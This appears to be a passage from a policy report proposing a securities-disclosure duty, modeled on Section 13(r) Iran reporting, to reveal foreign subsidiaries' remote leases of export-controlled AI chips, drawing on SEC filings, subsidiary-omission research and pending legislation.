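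Article 12 of China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids anyone to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organizations, and those harmed can sue. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that companies could break this law by following US guidance against the use of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. An operator with business in China could therefore be sued there for cutting off a Chinese tenant, even if keeping the tenant would risk a penalty from BIS. Such an operator would have reason to be vague when telling investors why a lease was canceled.

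These laws probably explain only part of the silence about foreign leases. The Data Security Law's restriction covers data stored in China, but a Japanese operator keeps its own copy of a lease in Japan. Datasection said it would not name its customer because the customer had asked it not to and because of confidentiality obligations. An American tenant might have demanded the same.

Since July 2025, companies listed in mainland China have been able to hide a commercial secret from investors by using a code name or a general description in a filing. They must keep a record of what they withheld and report it to the Chinese authorities. Hong Kong's securities regulator can also excuse a company from publishing price-sensitive news if a foreign law, which could include mainland Chinese law, forbids its release.

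The table compares the main filings and Sharetronic's invoices. The "end user" column shows what the company itself disclosed.

| Document | Subsidiary or intermediary named | Chip type | Quantity | Place | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasection's order notice, July 2025 | NowNaw Japan | B200 | 5,000 | Osaka | Withheld |
| Datasection's order notice, December 2025 | NowNaw Japan | B300 | Not given in this notice | Sydney | Withheld |
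| Datasection's termination notice, August 2026 | NowNaw Japan and Inno Japan | Not given | Not given | Not given | Withheld |
| Sharetronic's invoices, May and June 2025 | A subsidiary in Shenzhen | Server models only | 308 servers | Not established | Not given |
| Nvidia's Form 8-K, April 2025 | None | H20 | Not given | China and other D:5 countries | Not given |
| AMD's Form 8-K, April 2025 | None | MI308 | Not given | China and other D:5 countries | Not given |

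## Whether a specific reporting duty would expose more

Congress already requires listed companies to report some dealings that may matter more to foreign policy than to investors. Since February 2013, Section 13(r) of the Securities Exchange Act has required issuers to disclose certain business with Iran, whatever its size. A similar duty for AI chips would require issuers to report the restricted computing power that they and their foreign subsidiaries use, even when the cost is too small to be material.

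### How companies report business with Iran

Congress created Section 13(r) in a sanctions law of August 2012. The text on the website of OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, sets out these steps:

1. The issuer identifies any covered dealings that it or an affiliate knowingly carried out during the period. They include certain work in Iran's energy and financial sectors, and transactions with Iran's government or with people whose property the United States has frozen over terrorism or weapons proliferation.
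2. In its annual or quarterly report, the issuer describes each dealing, gives the gross revenue and net profit, and states whether it intends to continue.
3. It files a separate notice with the SEC at the same time.
4. The SEC publishes the disclosure and sends the report to the president and four congressional committees.
5. The president must open an investigation into possible sanctions and decide within 180 days whether to impose them. Dealings with Iran's government do not trigger this step by themselves.

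SEC staff confirmed, in answers reproduced by PwC (2012), that an affiliate is any company that controls the issuer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. They added that a company with no covered dealings doesn't have to say so. A US license excuses a company from reporting a deal with Iran's government, but a foreign government's approval does not.

More than 100 issuers reported dealings in the first six weeks, according to JD Supra. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies accounted for much of the activity, and most of it was not sanctionable at the time. The *Form IRANNOTICE Files Dataset*, a data vendor's copy of SEC records, contains 4,461 notices from January 2013 to mid-June 2026. Its monthly counts add up to 537 notices in 2014 and 210 in 2025. The number of companies is smaller, because a company with continuing business in Iran files a new notice with each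 report. Many companies may have stopped dealing with Iran, so the decline does not show that companies became less honest.

Companies have reported very small sums. Shearman & Sterling's *Section 219 Iran Notices Update* (2018), a law firm's survey of the filings, mentions a Dutch retailer that disclosed €67 from selling a language book to two people who had it delivered to an Iranian embassy. Alibaba reported that subsidiaries of SoftBank, then one of its major shareholders, had supplied phone services and office supplies to Iran's embassy in Japan. SoftBank's profit was under $1,100, and Alibaba received none of it. No comparable rule requires Alibaba to report a lease of thousands of AI chips.

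The broad definition of an affiliate also produced reports of little use. The American oil company Laredo Petroleum disclosed two savings accounts at a British bank because affiliates of its largest investor also held more than 10% of another company connected with the bank.

### What the Iran reports led to

As of January 2018, Shearman & Sterling knew of no case in which the SEC had punished a company for breaking Section 13(r), and no president had publicly opened one of the investigations that the law requires. Many of the reported dealings did not require an investigation because they were with embassies or other parts of Iran's government, but others apparently did. Amazon, for example, reported selling about $1,300 worth of goods to someone on a US terrorism sanctions list.

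State governments made more use of the reports. Thirty states and the District of Columbia had laws or policies against investing public money in companies that did business in Iran or other sanctioned countries. Some of them wrote to companies that had disclosed such business. A company could therefore lose a pension fund's investment over dealings that federal law allowed.

The SEC sometimes questioned companies that had reported nothing. Akin Gump's *SEC Issues Comment Letter in Connection With New Iran Sanctions Disclosure Requirement* describes a shipowner whose vessel had carried Iranian oil to China. SEC staff told the company to evaluate whether it should have disclosed the transaction and, if so, to amend its annual report.

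A duty modeled on Section 13(r) would probably reveal some foreign leases, because firms omit them mainly for their small cost and the duty would apply regardless of cost. The experience with Iran gives less reason to expect that the government would act on the disclosures.

### What companies leave out of subsidiary lists

*Strategic Subsidiary Disclosure* (Dyreng, Hoopes and colleagues, 2020) compares companies' confidential reports to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, with their public lists of subsidiaries in Exhibit 21. Researchers can rarely make this kind of comparison, but one member of the team worked at the IRS. Most companies appeared to follow the SEC's rules. Omissions were more common when a subsidiary was in a tax haven, when the company received more media scrutiny, and when its disclosures had other signs of low quality, such as letters from the SEC.

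Dyreng and colleagues put the finding more strongly in a preliminary draft from January 2018, stressing that some companies left out subsidiaries large enough to require disclosure under the rules. The published paper's description of nondisclosure as "low" is the safer summary. In Duke Fuqua's *Majority of Publicly Traded U.S. Multinational Firms Use Tax Havens*, his business school's account of the research, Dyreng suggests that companies fear bad publicity, since the IRS already knows about the subsidiaries.

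Companies can also leave many subsidiaries out of their SEC filings without breaking any rule. Citizens for Tax Justice, an American advocacy group, compared the subsidiaries that 27 companies, mostly banks, reported to the Federal Reserve and to the SEC. The companies reported 16,389 to the Federal Reserve but only 2,210, about 13 percent as many, to the SEC. Goldman Sachs reported 3,057 to the Federal Reserve and 76 to the SEC. The two agencies count subsidiaries differently, and a few companies reported more to the SEC than to the Federal Reserve. But most of the difference probably comes from the SEC's exemption for subsidiaries that are not significant.

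This suggests that lawful omissions may hide more computing power than cheating does. A subsidiary that only rents chips will usually be small enough to leave out, which a specific duty would no longer allow. However, companies under scrutiny in the tax haven study were more likely to conceal things, and a Chinese developer that fears the Entity List has a stronger motive to do so than a company worried about newspaper stories. Dyreng and colleagues could detect omissions because the IRS had a second list, but BIS has no complete record of who rents chips abroad.

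### When the SEC asks about national security

The SEC could ask companies about foreign computing power without a new law. Its staff already send companies letters about business with countries the United States designates as state sponsors of terrorism, and a dedicated SEC office helps write them. The research firm Audit Analytics counted 147 companies that received such letters in 2012 and 144 in 2013. In one letter, the staff told a Chinese airline to consider investor sentiment when judging what was material, including how investors react to companies operating in Iran or Sudan.

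Questions about terrorism in these letters may distract SEC staff from accounting errors. Hills, Kubic and Mayew (2020) examined this possibility in *SEC Disclosure Regulation of State Sponsors of Terrorism and Financial Reporting Oversight*. They studied more than 17,800 letters from 2005 to 2016 and looked for companies that later corrected their accounts. They counted the SEC as having caught an error if its letter had raised the same topic and the company made the correction during the review or within 135 days.

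SEC staff were 44 to 65 percent less likely, depending on the statistical model, to catch an error when their letter also mentioned state sponsors of terrorism. They also asked fewer questions about accounting in those letters. Questions about other business risks had no such effect. Hills and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2021. The share of SEC letters that mentioned state sponsors of terrorism rose from 2 percent in 2005 to 12 percent in EY's 2018 survey.

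The study does not prove that the terrorism questions caused the missed errors. A company with complicated foreign business may be more likely both to deal with Sudan and to have errors that are hard to find. The researchers used several methods to reduce this problem but acknowledged that it limits their conclusions. They also did not measure the benefits of the terrorism questions.

Reviewing disclosures about computing power could distract the SEC even more, because its accountants and lawyers would have to learn what TPP is and when two data centers count as linked. A form with fixed questions would take less of their time than individual letters, and BIS could check the technical answers.

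### Current proposals

Congress has paid more attention to rewarding informants than to making companies report. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* in April 2025. On May 20, 2026, Rounds proposed replacing the bill's whole text, according to congress.wiki's copy of Senate proceedings (*Record*, 2026). Warner's office announced on May 22 that the Senate had passed the bill unanimously (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A House committee had approved its own version in April, according to CongressDocket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

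The bill copies an SEC program that pays people who report securities violations. In its *Issue Brief*, IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, credits the SEC program with helping to produce more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. IAPS expects the bill's program to cover its own costs because the rewards would come from fines.

Informants could give BIS evidence of what a company knew, which it often lacks. Lawfare reports that BIS is reluctant to fine companies without such evidence. As an example of how violations escape notice, it says TSMC did not tell the US authorities that it had made chips for Huawei until TechInsights, a research company, identified one of them. By then, millions of chips had gone to China.

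Whistleblower rewards would cover private companies such as Megaspeed, which a securities rule would miss. But the rewards depend on a fine, so nobody would earn a reward for revealing a lawful lease. An employee who knew that Tencent was behind Datasection's orders in 2025 would probably not have qualified.

Other recent measures focus on the safety of AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to disclose where they rent chips.

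Six American companies, including Nvidia and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under a voluntary accord with the White House, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. If those standards covered export compliance, an auditor could test how Nvidia checks its cloud customers. No Chinese developer has signed the accord, and an auditor's findings would not necessarily become public.

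Neither the informant bill, the California law nor the accord as announced would make a listed company tell investors about restricted chips it uses remotely. The Chip Security Act would come closer by requiring reports on changes of end user, but those reports would go to the government and might not cover a new remote tenant.

### What a workable report would contain

A specific duty could use the Remote Access Rule's threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP but apply it to everything a corporate group rents or owns abroad. Suppose a developer with its headquarters in Shanghai and its shares in New York uses 800 H100s in Norway for a full quarter, and 300 more in Malaysia for six weeks through a reseller:

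| Item | First site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| User | Singapore subsidiary | Singapore subsidiary |
| Ultimate parent and headquarters | Listed developer, Shanghai | Listed developer, Shanghai |
| Place and operator | Norway, Operator A | Malaysia, Operator B |
| Intermediary | None | Singapore reseller |
| Chips | 800 H100s | 300 H100s |
| Aggregate TPP | 12,665,600 | 4,749,600 |
| Chip-hours reserved | 1,728,000 | 302,400 |
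| US license | Number, or reason for having none | Number, or reason for having none |

The group's total is 17,415,200 TPP. A supplier to the Malaysian site would see at most the second figure. The same form would also reveal a developer that rented 700 chips at each of ten sites to keep each one below the threshold.

Unlike aggregate TPP, the chip-hours show how long the company reserved the hardware. BIS would still have to ask about models and customers.

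The duty should cover a narrower group of companies than Section 13(r) does. If it covered only an issuer and the companies it controls, the developer would report its Singapore subsidiary but not the computing power of a large shareholder. Operators would also file reports naming their tenants. BIS could then compare the developer's report with the operators' reports, much as Dyreng and colleagues compared two lists of subsidiaries.

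Section 13(r) lets a company with nothing to report stay silent. A form on computing power should instead ask for a yes or no answer. A false "no" would be a statement rather than a pure omission, so investors could still sue over it after the Macquarie decision if the missing facts were material.

### Objections

Many of the most important companies are not listed in the United States. The table shows which recent arrangements a duty on SEC filers would have covered.

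| Arrangement | Who would have had to report |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's reported leases in Southeast Asia | Alibaba |
| ByteDance's lease in Norway | Nscale, once it had to file regular reports, but not ByteDance |
| Tencent's reported use of chips through Datasection | Apparently nobody |
| Moonshot's alleged use of chips in Thailand | Not Moonshot; perhaps the operator, if it filed with the SEC |
| Megaspeed's purchases | Not Megaspeed |

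This is the most serious weakness of a securities rule. Other stock exchanges could adopt the same form, but that would still leave out private companies.

Companies would also object that the form reveals trade secrets. A rival that saw a developer's chip-hours could guess when the developer was training a new model. The SEC could publish ranges instead of exact figures, or delay publication for a year. The ultimate parent's name would be harder to withhold, because the report's main purpose is to disclose it.

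Companies could also give vague answers. In its Iran disclosure, the drug company GSK stated that it had no direct knowledge of its distributors' customers, some of which might belong to the Iranian government. That may well have been true, but a cloud company that sells through resellers could write the same sentence every year. The form could require it to name each reseller, state how much computing power it sold through that reseller, and say whether it had asked for a client list. BIS could then look into the resellers whose clients the company listed as unknown.

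A specific reporting duty could also punish candor. In 2007 the SEC put a tool on its website that listed companies whose annual reports mentioned state sponsors of terrorism, but withdrew it in less than a month. The list could include a company that had disclosed a trivial dealing but would miss one that had hidden a large dealing.

Chinese secrecy law could prevent some companies from answering, but several large Chinese companies filed Iran reports. PetroChina reported a bank that its parent controlled, and China Mobile reported its parent's roaming agreements with Iranian phone companies. Those filings predate China's 2021 Data Security Law, and a developer today might need permission to give similar information to a foreign government agency. The form could require the developer to state which items the law prevented it from reporting. The operator's report would often supply the missing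 information, because the operator's copy of the lease is outside China.

Both Chinese companies have since left the New York Stock Exchange, for reasons unrelated to the Iran reports. The exchange removed China Mobile in 2021 after a US investment ban, and PetroChina withdrew in 2022 during a dispute over audits. A new duty would give others one more reason to leave or not to list in New York. But leaving the exchange doesn't immediately end a company's duties to the SEC. To end them, a foreign company generally has to show that it has fewer than 300 American holders or that US trading makes up no more than 5 percent of the worldwide total, which Alibaba would find difficult.

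A company might also fear that its report would be used against it. Corporations have no constitutional right to withhold records on the ground that they are incriminating, although individual employees can refuse to testify against themselves. But the company could lose credit for voluntary self-disclosure if BIS first learned the facts from the report. Honeywell and Eli Lilly dealt with a similar problem by disclosing their Iran-related shipments to OFAC as well as to investors. BIS could count a timely report as the first step of a self-disclosure. Because the form would cover lawful leases too, filing it would not amount to admitting a violation.

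### Public or confidential filing

Companies could be required to file the same information with BIS alone. This requirement would cover more companies, because BIS can make reporting a condition of buying American chips, whether or not the buyer is listed in New York.

| | Public filing with the SEC | Confidential filing with BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Issuers that report to the SEC | Any company that needs chips under the EAR |
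| Likely detail | Countries, parent companies and ranges of TPP | Exact sites, chips, tenants and intermediaries |
| Who can check it | Investors, reporters, researchers and rivals | BIS and agencies with which it shares the report |
| Main reason to omit something | Bad publicity and loss of investors | Penalties and loss of chip supplies |
| If the government does nothing | Outsiders can ask why | Outsiders may never know |

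Research on subsidiaries supports confidential filing as a way to get more detail, since some companies told the IRS about places they left out of public lists. But the IRS can audit a company and fine it for a false return, while BIS would have far less power over a private developer in Beijing that rented its chips through a foreign reseller. BIS could refuse licenses to the operator if it discovered the lease.

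Public filings let people outside government notice mistakes. Outsiders sometimes find what officials have missed, as TechInsights did when it identified TSMC's chip. If Alibaba reported a range of TPP for Malaysia, analysts could compare it with satellite estimates of data center capacity and local power use.

The two methods could be combined. Tenants and operators would send BIS the full form, and issuers would publish a short version with the parent's name, the country and a range of TPP. BIS could also publish each country's total every quarter, which would give researchers a firmer figure than their estimate of a million rented H100-equivalents. But in a country with only one large Chinese tenant, the total would reveal that company's computing power almost exactly.
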